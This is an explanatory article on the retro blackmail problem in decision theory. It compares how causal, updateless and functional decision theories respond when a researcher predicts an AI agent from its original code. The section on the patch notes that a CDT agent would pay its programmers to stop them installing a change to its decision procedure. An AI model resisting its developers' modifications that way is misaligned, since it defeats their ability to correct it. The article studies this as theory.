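# The Retro Blackmail Problem in Decision Theory

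## What is the retro blackmail problem?

The retro blackmail problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between acts. A blackmailer has a copy of the program that an artificial agent started out with. The blackmailer can do the agent great harm, but only by suffering the same harm, so he makes the threat only when he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent knows all this and has a chance to rewrite its own program before the blackmailer decides whether to make the threat. It would do best to become an agent that never pays. But an agent that starts out using causal decision theory, the standard theory in academic work, leaves itself unchanged and ends up paying.

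Soares and Fallenstein (2014), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), devised the retro blackmail problem in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* as an example of a fault in decision-making that an intelligent machine would not repair in itself. They were responding to the suggestion that programmers could leave the machine to repair such faults.

### Background

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. A CDT agent compares acts using causal counterfactuals, which are imagined worlds where the act and its effects change but everything else stays fixed. For example, people carry umbrellas more often when it rains, but carrying an umbrella does not cause rain. A CDT agent deciding whether to carry one therefore imagines the same weather either way and considers only how wet it would get.

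The computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal graphs make the idea exact. Draw an arrow from each cause to its effects, and give the agent's act a point of its own on the graph. To test an act, cut the arrows that run into that point, set it to the act in question, and recompute whatever lies downstream. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, a CDT agent picks the act *a* that maximises

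E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)

where V is the value of the outcome, "do" stands for the cutting and setting, and *x* is what the agent has observed. The agent treats its observations as settled facts, which will matter once it has seen a blackmail message.

CDT can do poorly when something outside the agent is correlated with its choice but not caused by it. Decision theorists call such cases Newcomblike problems, after a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the puzzle, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear one that holds $1,000. A predictor with a 99% record has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to take both. A CDT agent treats the contents as fixed, reasons that the clear box adds $1,000 either way, and takes both. The predictor has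 usually predicted this, so the agent usually leaves with $1,000. Less accurate predictors can also create such problems. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an AI system dealing with its own programmers, who know its workings and can guess its choice nine times in ten.

To precommit is to bind oneself now to a later act that one would not otherwise choose. A CDT agent that learns about the boxes before the predictor makes her prediction will want to precommit to taking one box, if it can, because doing so causes her to fill the box.

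A program can precommit by rewriting its own decision procedure, which is called self-modification. Suppose someone is about to copy a CDT agent and have it play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the agent stays as it is, it and its copy will both defect and, in Soares and Fallenstein's version of the game, score 1 each. The agent therefore rewrites itself to cooperate before it is copied, because the copy will then inherit the change and both will score 2.

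### Counterfactual blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein introduce retro blackmail with a simpler case, counterfactual blackmail, which doesn't involve self-modification. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. An AI researcher, known for honesty and for skill at predicting AI systems, acquires the agent's source code and can then predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once deployed, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million within that time. The researcher would send the agent proof of the deployment along with the demand, but is very risk-averse and will deploy the virus only when quite sure that the agent will pay.

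When the message arrives, a CDT agent reasons that the virus is already out whether or not it pays. It loses $100 million if it pays and at least $150 million if it refuses, so it pays. The researcher released the virus because they had read the agent's code and knew it would pay. If the code had shown that the agent would refuse, the researcher would not have released the virus and the agent would have lost nothing.

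Before the theft, committing to refuse has good causal effects, even though refusing after the blackmail arrives does not. If the agent knows that someone is about to steal its code, changing the code first will affect what the thief reads, and so what the thief predicts and does. A CDT agent would therefore pay to bind itself to refuse, as Soares and Fallenstein point out. On their figures, if the blackmail were certain, any price below $100 million would be worth paying.

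### The problem stated

Retro blackmail keeps the virus, the sums of money and the cautious researcher, but Soares and Fallenstein change two things. First, the researcher now has the agent's original source code, from before any self-modification. Second, the agent, which knows the situation, has an opportunity to rewrite itself after the researcher takes the code but before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus. The researcher knows about this opportunity and has to allow for it in the prediction.

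The case depends on that last condition. The researcher has to predict what the program will turn itself into once it learns of the threat, and whether the resulting agent will pay. Asking whether the original program would pay if it received a blackmail message is not enough. The researcher could, for example, run the original program on a private computer, tell it everything the real agent knows, give it the same chance to rewrite itself, and then send it the demand. If the program rewrites itself to refuse, the researcher learns this from the original code alone and does not deploy the virus.

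The events run in this order:

1. The agent begins to run on its original source code.
2. The researcher obtains a copy of that code.
3. The agent, aware of the threat, rewrites itself or leaves itself alone.
4. The researcher works out from the original code what the agent does at step 3 and whether it will then pay.
5. The researcher deploys the virus or drops the plan.
6. If the virus is out, the agent either pays and so deactivates it, or refuses and lets it go off.

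Soares and Fallenstein list the agent's payoffs for the three possible outcomes as 0, −100 and −150. The researcher's payoffs follow from the size of the demand and the damage.

| Outcome | Agent ($ million) | Researcher ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| No virus | 0 | 0 |
| Virus deployed, agent pays | −100 | +100 |
| Virus deployed, agent refuses | −150 | −150 |

The agent wants the outcome in the top row, and gets it if its original code leads it to refuse in the end. A CDT agent could make itself refuse at step 3, but it doesn't, because it believes it can no longer affect the prediction made from its old code.

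How confident does the researcher have to be? Soares and Fallenstein give no figure, but their payoffs imply a minimum. Let *p* be the probability that the agent pays. Deploying the virus then brings the researcher, in millions of dollars, an expected

100*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 250*p* − 150

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than 0.6. A risk-neutral researcher, who cares only about the average result, therefore needs more than a 60% chance of payment. The risk-averse researcher of the story needs more than that, and so would anyone who had to spend money on the virus.

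The break-even probability depends heavily on the ratio of the damage to the demand. If the blackmailer demands *D* and stands to lose *L*, it is *L*/(*L* + *D*). Yudkowsky and Soares later reworked counterfactual blackmail into a case they call Mechanical Blackmail, where the demand is $1,000 and each side stands to lose $1,000,000. By the same formula, their blackmailer needs to be about 99.9% sure that the victim will pay. The researcher with the virus has much more room for error, and a fairly rough reading of the agent's code might be enough to make the scheme profitable on average.

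"Retro" refers to the agent's past, because the researcher's prediction starts from a program that was complete before the agent made any choices. This is what retro blackmail adds to counterfactual blackmail, where a CDT agent with enough warning can protect itself. In both problems, the virus needs no further decision from the researcher once deployed, which makes the threat believable. But the researcher has not committed in advance to carrying out the threat. At step 5 they are still free to drop the plan, and they will drop it if they expect a refusal. If they were bound to deploy the virus whatever the agent did, refusing would not prevent the attack. It would only turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million, and there would be no puzzle about why the agent pays.

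### Origin, and a different blackmail problem

In *Why Ain't You Rich?*, a talk at Purdue University on 18 September 2014, Soares (2014) asked whether there is a formal theory of rationality that people would want a superintelligent machine to use. The talk's published abstract contains no blackmail case. MIRI released *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* as technical report 2014-7 on 16 December, according to its *New report* (2014). Soares and Fallenstein posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in July 2015, and later writers often date it to that year. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, a shorter paper they wrote for a 2015 conference on artificial general intelligence, argues against CDT using a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents rather than a blackmail case.

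The longer paper includes another blackmail story, Evidential Blackmail, with similar characters but a different victim. The agent has invested in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends a letter asking for $100 million, but only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The letter explains this rule.

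The problem is aimed at evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that an agent should choose the act it would be most pleased to learn it had done. For an EDT agent holding the letter, paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, and refusing would be evidence that there is one. The agent pays because it prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million. But paying does not prevent a scandal. Averaged over all cases, including the rare scandals it suffers anyway, an agent that pays such letters loses $100.2 million, while an agent that refuses them loses $0.6 million.

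Yudkowsky and Soares retell this story with a rumour of termites in place of the scandal. They call it XOR Blackmail, after "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. The letter-writer has no power over the termites, whereas the researcher in retro blackmail decides whether to release the virus. A CDT agent correctly refuses to pay the letter-writer, because paying cannot affect whether the house is infested.

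## Why does a causal agent pay even when it can rewrite itself?

Soares and Fallenstein devised retro blackmail to answer the suggestion that an AI could repair its own decision-making. The argument is that a capable AI would presumably notice that CDT was losing it money and switch to a better procedure. Choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision, so a machine that makes decisions well should also make that one well.

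### How far self-repair goes

Soares and Fallenstein accept that intelligent systems would generally have reason to improve their own decision-making. They also accept that a CDT agent that can rewrite itself could remove much of the behaviour that costs it money, as it does when it changes its code before a theft.

The same kind of repair works in more ordinary settings. In the post *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, Soares describes a job candidate whose manner reveals how they will behave. A candidate who will act boldly looks confident on arrival and gets a job worth $100,000, while one who will act timidly looks shy and gets nothing. If a candidate who looks shy then acts boldly, the interviewers laugh, which Soares values at −$10. During the interview, a CDT agent treats the interviewer's first impression as settled. Acting boldly then gains it nothing if it looked confident and costs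 it $10 if it looked shy, so it acts timidly. It therefore looked shy on arrival and doesn't get the job. But a CDT agent that thinks about the interview beforehand will bind itself to act boldly, because doing so causes it to look confident. To act boldly, it must stop using CDT during the interview.

Soares and Fallenstein show where such repairs stop with a longer version of the Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and its copy:

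1. At *t* = 1, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
2. At *t* = 2, someone copies it.
3. At *t* = 3, the agent and the copy each have a chance to rewrite themselves.
4. At *t* = 4, they play the game.

As before, each scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 3 and the cooperator 0.

At *t* = 1, a CDT agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. Suppose it misses this chance and is still using CDT at *t* = 3. The copy now exists separately, so the agent assigns a fixed probability *p* that the copy cooperates. Defecting then has an expected payoff of 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1, and cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*p*. Rewriting itself to cooperate appears to lose one point whatever *p* is, so the agent declines. The copy runs the same program, so it makes the same calculation and also declines. Both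 score 1 instead of the 2 they would have scored by cooperating.

The agent's preferences and the game are the same at both times, but what the agent counts as an effect of its choice changes. A rewrite at *t* = 1 affects the copy's behaviour, but a choice at *t* = 3 doesn't. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its way of constructing counterfactuals. A CDT agent's preferences can stay the same while its optimization target changes, because it constructs a new causal counterfactual for each decision and holds fixed whatever has already happened. Judged from *t* = 1, its later self will have the wrong target, so the agent will pay to bind that later self.

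### What a CDT agent turns itself into

According to Soares and Fallenstein, if the agent could adopt any decision procedure at time *t*, it would pick one that always does what would have been best by a causal counterfactual constructed at *t*. This stops the drift, but it also makes permanent the agent's view at *t* of what it cannot influence. The new procedure does well in Newcomblike problems that begin after *t* but badly in those that began before.

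Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft article from an online encyclopaedia, uses the name Son-of-CDT for the procedure that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to follow. In its example, a CDT agent becomes able to rewrite itself at 7am and may face Newcomb's two boxes later that morning. If the predictor scans the agent's brain at 8am, she will see the new program, so the agent counts her prediction as an effect of the rewrite. A program that takes only one box will cause her to put $1,000,000 in it. If she scanned the agent's brain at 6am, the agent thinks it is too late to influence her, and a program that takes both boxes seems to add $1,000 whatever she predicted. The agent therefore writes a program that takes one box after an 8am scan and both boxes after a 6am scan.

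From the 6am scan, the predictor works out that the agent will rewrite itself at 7am and that the new program will make an exception for scans taken before 7am. She therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. If the agent had been going to write a program without the exception, she would have foreseen that too, and it would have gotten $1,000,000. Arbital applies the same cut-off to clones. The rewritten agent cooperates with a selfish clone made after 7am but defects against one made before, even though the older clone will rewrite itself in the same way when it gets the chance.

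Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes a predictor who examines the original CDT agent and works out what successor it will write. The successor takes both boxes against this predictor. Any further agents it writes keep the original cut-off, so more rewriting doesn't remove the problem.

These descriptions are informal, and people have questioned them in online discussions. One doubter asked why a CDT agent would write in the exception for old predictions at all. The doubter argued that an agent trying to make as many paperclips as possible would prefer a successor without the exception, because that successor would do well in more Newcomblike problems, gain more resources and make more paperclips. Someone replied that a CDT agent doesn't see this advantage. It calculates that the old predictions will stay the same whichever successor it builds, so the exception brings in an extra $1,000 each time.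 The doubter had assumed that the predictor would revise her prediction when a new successor arrived, and accepted that this was a feature of one particular set-up.

Another doubt concerns agents that merely resemble one another, such as friends who come to think alike about voting over a summer after the rewrite. As the Arbital draft is worded, Son-of-CDT would take account of the match between its friends' votes and its own, because the match arose after the rewrite. But a CDT agent has no obvious reason to build in that concern, since rewriting itself doesn't generally cause its friends to vote differently. The shorter Arbital entry is worded more carefully, and limits the concern to things causally downstream of Son-of-CDT's creation.

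Both versions also assume that the agent expects its results to depend on what it chooses, not on how it chooses. If it expected someone to reward agents for picking options in alphabetical order, it might rewrite itself to do that. These doubts don't affect the narrower claim that the retro blackmail argument requires, which is that a CDT agent expects no gain from changing how it responds to predictions made from its old code.

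### The case against the patch

The rewrite that would save the agent from retro blackmail is one that makes it refuse all such demands. Soares and Fallenstein call this a patch. When a CDT agent considers installing it, the researcher's prediction enters the calculation as the behaviour of a separate agent, an instance of the original program with its own chance to install the patch. The real agent takes the instance's choice as given and works out its own result in each case, in millions of dollars:

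| Predicted instance | Agent installs the patch | Agent stays unpatched |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the patch, so there is no virus | 0 | 0 |
| Stays unpatched, so the researcher deploys the virus | −150 | −100 |

If the instance would refuse, the researcher doesn't deploy the virus, and the real agent loses nothing with or without the patch. If the instance would pay, the researcher deploys the virus either way, and the patch raises the agent's loss from $100 million to $150 million. Since the patch can only make things worse, the agent doesn't apply it. The researcher sees from the original code that the agent will reason this way and deploys the virus, and the agent pays.

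Let *q* be the probability the agent assigns to the instance staying unpatched. The agent expects to lose $150*q* million with the patch and $100*q* million without it, so the patch appears to cost $50*q* million. If its programmers were about to install the patch, a CDT agent would pay them not to. Soares and Fallenstein note that *q* could consistently be 1, depending on how one draws the causal graph, and that the agent would then pay $49 million to prevent the patch. It would lose $149 million in all but think it had saved $1 million, because it expected to lose $150 million with the patch.

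The belief that *q* is 1 is also self-confirming. If the agent assigns *q* any value above zero, it stays unpatched, and so does the instance, which reasons the same way. Only an agent certain that the instance would refuse could expect to lose nothing by installing the patch, and even that agent would see no benefit in doing so.

Letting the agent rewrite itself earlier, before the researcher has the code, doesn't help. An early rewrite works in counterfactual blackmail, but here the researcher gets the original source code no matter when the theft happens, and no rewrite can change the original. The agent would therefore judge even a rewrite in its first second of running to be too late. Only the programmers could have made the change in time, before they switched the agent on.

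This limits one defence of CDT. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that a CDT agent could commit to accepting deals that turn out worse for it afterwards, if that is the best policy in advance. In retro blackmail, though, a CDT agent never believes that committing would do any good.

The dispute is over whether the agent should hold the instance's choice fixed while varying its own. The instance runs the same program, has the same information and faces the same choice. If the researcher predicts perfectly, either both install the patch or neither does, so only two of the four results in the table can occur: 0 if both install it and −100 if neither does. An agent that compared those two results would install the patch. Soares and Fallenstein want a decision theory under which agents reason this way. A defender of CDT can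 answer that nothing the agent does now will change what the old code does, and that a rational agent should count only what it can change.

In a reply to a reader, Soares called this a flaw that CDT agents do not recognize as one. A CDT agent that is about to meet a future copy of itself calculates that it will do badly, so it fixes the problem. In retro blackmail, it calculates that rewriting itself to refuse payment would only make things worse.

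### What follows for AI design

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers cannot leave the choice of decision theory to the AI. An intelligent agent has reason to get better at hitting its current optimization target, but by default it has no reason to change that target. Giving an AI the right preferences is therefore not enough, because it could still judge its options by the wrong counterfactuals.

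The argument uses an idealised CDT agent that knows everything about its world and calculates the expected value of every option, which no real machine could do. Soares and Fallenstein use it to argue that a practical system built to approximate causal reasoning would be approximating unsatisfactory behaviour. This gives designers reason to worry, though the thought experiment can't show how much of the fault a rough approximation would have.

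Soares and Fallenstein consider an approach from the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the case where nobody finds a satisfactory decision theory before such machines arrive. The AI would work out which theory people would have wanted if they had had more time to think. But the designers would first have to trust the AI to make that decision, and it isn't clear that present decision theory is good enough even for this. Using CDT as a stopgap would also be difficult, because CDT treats the agent's act as a single point on a causal graph, whereas a real machine's act comes from a great many transistors, which can break or overheat. The designers would have to decide where in the machine's workings the act begins, and what counts as an observation.

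Rob Bensinger later wrote in *Comment on decision theory* that MIRI worked on decision theory because puzzles about counterfactuals, coordination and whether to update on one's observations pointed to gaps in the best current understanding of what good reasoning is and how it works. The aim, he wrote, was not to ensure that advanced AI systems would be "decision-theoretic".

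## Which decision theories refuse, and how?

Soares and Fallenstein's candidate for a theory that refuses is updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in a 2009 forum post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. UDT combines policy selection with logical counterfactuals. An agent using policy selection chooses the best mapping from observations to acts, without first updating on what it has observed, and then follows that mapping. A logical counterfactual is an imagined case in which a decision algorithm gives a different output everywhere that someone runs or predicts it. Policy selection is enough to make an agent refuse in counterfactual blackmail, but a CDT agent that adopts it still pays in retro blackmail.

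### Policy selection

In the blackmail problems, a policy is a rule for what the agent will do if it receives a message proving that the virus is out. A CDT agent takes the message as given, but an agent that selects policies compares "pay if blackmailed" with "refuse if blackmailed" before taking any message into account. The first policy leads the researcher to release the virus and costs the agent $100 million. The second costs nothing, because the researcher foresees the refusal and drops the plan. The agent therefore adopts the second policy, and it refuses even if a message does arrive.

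The agent sets aside the message when deciding how to answer it. Soares and Fallenstein explain that the researcher predicts what the agent would do on seeing the virus. The agent therefore acts as if it can't tell whether it is seeing the real virus or is only part of the prediction. It gives up nothing in ordinary situations, because it can still choose a policy of responding to each observation in the usual way.

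Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of CDT that selects policies but still judges them by their causal effects. It refuses in counterfactual blackmail, provided the agent judges the policies as of a time before the theft, when its choice could still affect what the thief reads. In retro blackmail, no moment in the agent's life is early enough, so refusing still looks more expensive than paying, and the agent pays.

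### Logical counterfactuals

A CDT agent imagines changing only its own physical act, while the predicted instance behaves as before. A UDT agent instead imagines its algorithm giving a different output, which changes the behaviour of both. It therefore compares losing nothing if both refuse with losing $100 million if both pay. It doesn't consider refusing while the instance pays, the possibility that leads a CDT agent to pay.

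Dai models the world as a computer program that calls the agent's code at various points. The agent asks how the whole program would run if its code returned one output instead of another. It traces the difference through every call to its code, and through any other routine that always gives the same answers as its code. The program for retro blackmail calls the code once when the researcher makes the prediction and again if the message arrives, and the agent chooses one answer for both calls.

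An agent that uses logical counterfactuals but updates on everything it sees, instead of selecting a policy, would have the opposite gap. In counterfactual blackmail, if it has no warning, it first decides after the virus is out. It disregards the cases with no virus and pays, as a CDT agent would. In retro blackmail, it decides whether to rewrite itself before anyone has released a virus. It reasons that the instance will decide the same way, so it installs the patch and the researcher leaves it alone. Soares and Fallenstein don't discuss this combination, but its behavior follows from the reasoning they recommend for retro blackmail.

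The table compares these theories on the two problems. It includes functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's theory that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision function.

| Theory | Counterfactual blackmail, without warning | Retro blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pays | Pays |
| CDT with policy selection | Refuses | Pays |
| Logical counterfactuals with updating | Pays | Refuses, after rewriting itself |
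| UDT | Refuses | Refuses |
| FDT | Refuses | Refuses, if it ran FDT from the start |

### Where the ideas came from

Soares and Fallenstein trace policy selection to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 that decisions should be made by choosing among global policies. They also note that the philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Dai's. Dai's first version of UDT selected the best output for the one input the agent had received. In 2010, after finding an apparent counterexample, Dai changed it to select the whole mapping from inputs to outputs.

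Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) examines a defence of standard decision theory by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. They held that a decision rule is not at fault if it brings disaster only on agents that cannot commit themselves in advance. Meacham suggests rejecting that claim. Retro blackmail raises a different difficulty for the defence, because the agent can bind itself but declines to.

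Credit for logical outputs is less settled. In their longer paper, Soares and Fallenstein say that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn discovered the idea independently, but in their shorter conference paper they name Dai and Yudkowsky. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) treats a decision as the output of an abstract computation that may also determine what happens elsewhere. He argues that a CDT agent able to modify itself would choose to imitate an agent that reasons this way "on a large class of problems". Retro blackmail is outside that class because the CDT agent sees no benefit in changing.

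### Finding the answer by proof

Soares and Fallenstein give an exact version of UDT that searches for mathematical proofs. A program E() describes the environment and computes the outcome. A program A(), which is part of that environment, computes the agent's policy. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the policies, looking for a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that if A() returns the policy then E() returns the outcome. It returns the first policy for which such a proof exists.

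For retro blackmail, the outcomes are 0, −100 and −150 and the policies are Pay and Refuse. The search runs as follows:

1. It takes the outcome 0 and the policy Pay. If A() returns Pay, the researcher's instance of A() also pays, so the researcher deploys the virus and the agent loses $100 million. There is no proof that A() = Pay → E() = 0.
2. It takes the outcome 0 and the policy Refuse. If A() returns Refuse, the instance also refuses, so there is no virus. This gives a proof that A() = Refuse → E() = 0.
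3. It returns Refuse.

The search ends before it reaches −100. If it had continued, it could have proved that A() = Pay → E() = −100. It could not have proved that either policy yields −150, because a perfect predictor never blackmails an agent that refuses.

For simplicity, Soares and Fallenstein leave out the agent's chance to rewrite itself. This doesn't affect the answer, because the original UDT code already refuses and gets 0, the best possible outcome, so no policy that involves rewriting itself, such as becoming an agent that pays, could do better. But the omission removes the difference between retro blackmail and counterfactual blackmail, since the researcher now reads the same code that the agent still runs. The example therefore shows that UDT refuses, but not whether it needs both of its ideas to do so.

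The first step could also go wrong because, in standard logic, a false statement implies everything. The agent will not pay, so if arithmetic could prove this, it could also prove that paying leads to an outcome of 0. The search would find that proof and return Pay. But then the agent would pay, and arithmetic would have proved something false. Assuming that arithmetic proves only truths, no such proof exists, and the search moves on to Refuse. Soares and Fallenstein credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with the general argument, which shows that the procedure avoids this problem whenever it evaluates its own choice.

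The argument gives no protection when the procedure evaluates a different program. If an agent's whole program is an instruction to refuse, it is easy to prove in arithmetic that the agent doesn't pay, and therefore that its paying would lead to an outcome of 0. If the procedure checks Pay first, it will name Pay as the best policy for this agent, which always refuses blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein give a similar example of a program that always outputs Low, although High is worth 3, Med 2 and Low 1. The procedure may name Med as the best choice. A designer therefore couldn't rely on the procedure to check whether another program decides well.

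The procedure also needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a search will ever end. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they are defining a good choice, not writing a practical program. For blackmail, the procedure's need for certainty is a more serious limit. If the researcher sometimes makes random mistakes, refusing no longer guarantees an outcome of 0, so there may be nothing to prove. A version that used probabilities would have to work out what would happen if the agent did something it certainly won't do, and ordinary conditional probability is undefined in that case.

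Even when the proofs exist, the agent can do badly. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human knows that the agent is a powerful predictor and writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. In a 2015 forum discussion, a reader objected that a UDT agent should make a policy of writing 5, so that people would have less reason to write 9. Soares agreed that an ideal theory should reason this way, but replied that the proof-based version does not, and that the difficult part was turning the philosophy into mathematics.

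### Committing before the universe began

In the same discussion, the reader suggested a repair that would keep CDT's causal reasoning, in which an agent acts as a CDT agent would have committed itself to act before the researcher took its code. Soares pointed out that a CDT agent wouldn't commit to refusing even then. The reader then moved the imagined commitment back to before the universe began. The agent's original code would not have been written yet, so a commitment to refuse could affect what the programmers write and what the researcher later reads.

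An agent that follows this proposal refuses in retro blackmail, which weakens the claim that an agent needs logical counterfactuals to refuse. Policy selection with causal reasoning is also enough if the agent may judge its policies from a time before it existed.

Soares answered that the proposal works only when the match between two agents comes from an earlier common cause. Retro blackmail has such a cause, because the agent and the researcher's instance both come from the programmers' code. For a case without one, he described two alien species that each build an AI soon after the universe begins, too far apart for any signal to pass between them. The AIs later meet and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Even if their algorithms match, no commitment by one, however early, could have caused the other to cooperate, so each AI defects under the proposal.

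The reader thought defecting was right in this case, but agreed that an AI should cooperate if it discovered that its opponent happened to have identical source code. That is a large concession, because the match would be a coincidence that no earlier commitment could explain. Soares used the aliens to argue that a general theory has to deal with logical connections directly, and did not intend them as a realistic case.

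### Functional decision theory

FDT applies the "do" operation from causal graphs to the agent's decision function. In Yudkowsky and Soares's notation, an FDT agent picks the act *a* that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

where *P* is the agent's probabilities, *x* is what it has observed, and *G* is a graph of what depends on what, including logical dependence. The CDT formula sets the physical act and takes *x* as a settled fact. The FDT formula sets what the decision function returns when given *x*, and everything that depends on that output changes with it, including other people's predictions. A blackmail message therefore tells the agent which output it is choosing, but doesn't rule out the case in which nobody sends a message. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses whole policies, but they use single acts because the difference doesn't matter in the problems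 they discuss.

In Mechanical Blackmail, a blackmailer has a computer program that would publish information incriminating both her and the agent, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once she starts it, only a payment of $1,000 within 24 hours can stop it. Fiona, an FDT agent, receives the demand and compares two possibilities. If her decision function returns "pay" on seeing the letter, the blackmailer will have predicted this, and Fiona loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", the blackmailer will almost certainly never have started the program. Fiona therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter.

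She also refuses if the blackmailer occasionally makes mistakes. If there is a 0.09% chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay, refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 demand. Above an error rate of 0.1%, paying is cheaper. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Fiona pays at an error rate of 0.011%, but this looks like a slip for 0.11%, since refusing would cost only $110 on average at the lower rate.

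The same calculation gives a much higher threshold for the virus. If the researcher always blackmails agents that pay, and wrongly blackmails a refuser with probability *e*, refusing costs $150*e* million on average. This is less than the $100 million cost of paying if *e* is below two-thirds. An FDT agent would therefore refuse even if the researcher were quite bad at recognising agents that refuse.

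Mechanical Blackmail, like counterfactual blackmail, gives the agent no opportunity to rewrite itself, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss retro blackmail. One can infer from FDT's rule that an agent that has used FDT from the start refuses retro blackmail. Such an agent's original code computes the same decision function as the agent does, so the prediction depends on that function's output.

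An FDT agent pays, however, if the programmers install FDT in a running CDT agent and the researcher, who has only the old code, doesn't foresee the change. The researcher's prediction then depends on what the old CDT program would do. The new FDT agent has no more influence over that than a CDT agent does, so refusing would only increase its loss.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that FDT is, as far as they know, "reflectively stable in fair problems", meaning that an FDT agent would see no advantage in rewriting itself to use another theory, provided that outcomes depend on how agents behave and not on which procedure they use. Fiona, for example, would not want to switch to CDT long enough to pay the blackmailer, because an agent disposed to switch would attract more blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares had no formal definition of a fair problem, so the claim rests on examples rather than a proof.

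### What the theories leave undefined

FDT's formula works only if someone supplies the graph *G*. Pearl showed how to work out causal connections from observation and experiment, but in 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares had no such method for logical connections. They called finding one perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

The trouble is that the agent has to imagine something impossible. A fixed program given a fixed input can return only one output, so supposing that it returns any other is a contradiction. People seem able to reason about such impossibilities. Soares and Fallenstein observe that one can imagine how the internet's encryption would fail if P equalled NP, meaning roughly that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. This reasoning would still seem sensible after someone had proved that P and NP differ. But in formal logic anything follows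 from a falsehood, so there is no formal way to tell this reasoning from nonsense.

In retro blackmail, the graph is easy to draw if the researcher runs an exact copy of the agent, but much harder if the researcher reads the code and forms an opinion, because that reasoning is a different algorithm from the agent's. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise its own algorithm when it is written in another programming language or disguised. They also describe an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma who copies the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. A person can draw that graph from the description, but Soares and Fallenstein had no general method for producing it. Other programs might match the agent's behaviour without referring to the agent at all. When a forum reader asked whether anyone had worked out how strongly similar but non-identical agents are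 connected, Soares replied that nobody had.

Proof search can find some connections between programs that are not copies of each other. Arbital's draft describes a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other, by a result in logic called Löb's theorem. A more cautious program, PrudentBot, also cooperates with the first program but defects against one that cooperates with everybody. However, these programs have exact access to each other's code, and according to the draft, the proof method captures the intended kind of reasoning only some of the time. The draft also leaves open whether the graph method can represent anything more complicated than the same algorithm running in two places.

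Yudkowsky and Soares regard the gap as a technical problem, not a reason to reject FDT. They argue that an FDT agent doesn't need to evaluate every impossible supposition, only questions such as how a predictor's forecast would differ if the agent's algorithm gave another answer. People already do this reasonably well when they notice that someone is predicting them, which suggests that workable rules of thumb exist even without a general theory.

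## Does the problem show that causal decision theory is wrong?

A defender of CDT can agree that the agent in retro blackmail loses $100 million and that an agent running FDT from the start would lose nothing, but still deny that CDT is wrong. The loss counts against CDT only if we should judge a theory of rational choice by how well its followers do in cases like this.

### A standard for choices or a program to run

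Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which states what makes a choice right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, explains the difference with chess. Checkmate settles who has won, but a player trying to win should follow rules of thumb, such as keeping the queen back early on, rather than think only about checkmate. Similarly, a utilitarian can believe that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and still do more good by following simple rules than by calculating.

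Ben Garfinkel relied on this distinction in an online exchange with Bensinger in 2019. Bensinger had argued that a CDT agent wants to stop using CDT, and that the procedure it would switch to is needlessly complicated. He cited retro blackmail to show that an agent loses money even with this new procedure. Garfinkel answered that philosophers who accept CDT usually accept it as a criterion, and a criterion can recommend using a different procedure. In ethics, few people treat that as a strong reason to reject a theory.

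Retro blackmail is an awkward case for this answer. A CDT agent warned of an ordinary Newcomb problem will adopt another decision procedure and do well, but in retro blackmail it will change nothing and pay. A defender of CDT therefore has to say that paying is right, given what the agent can still affect, and that the agent loses money because of code somebody else wrote.

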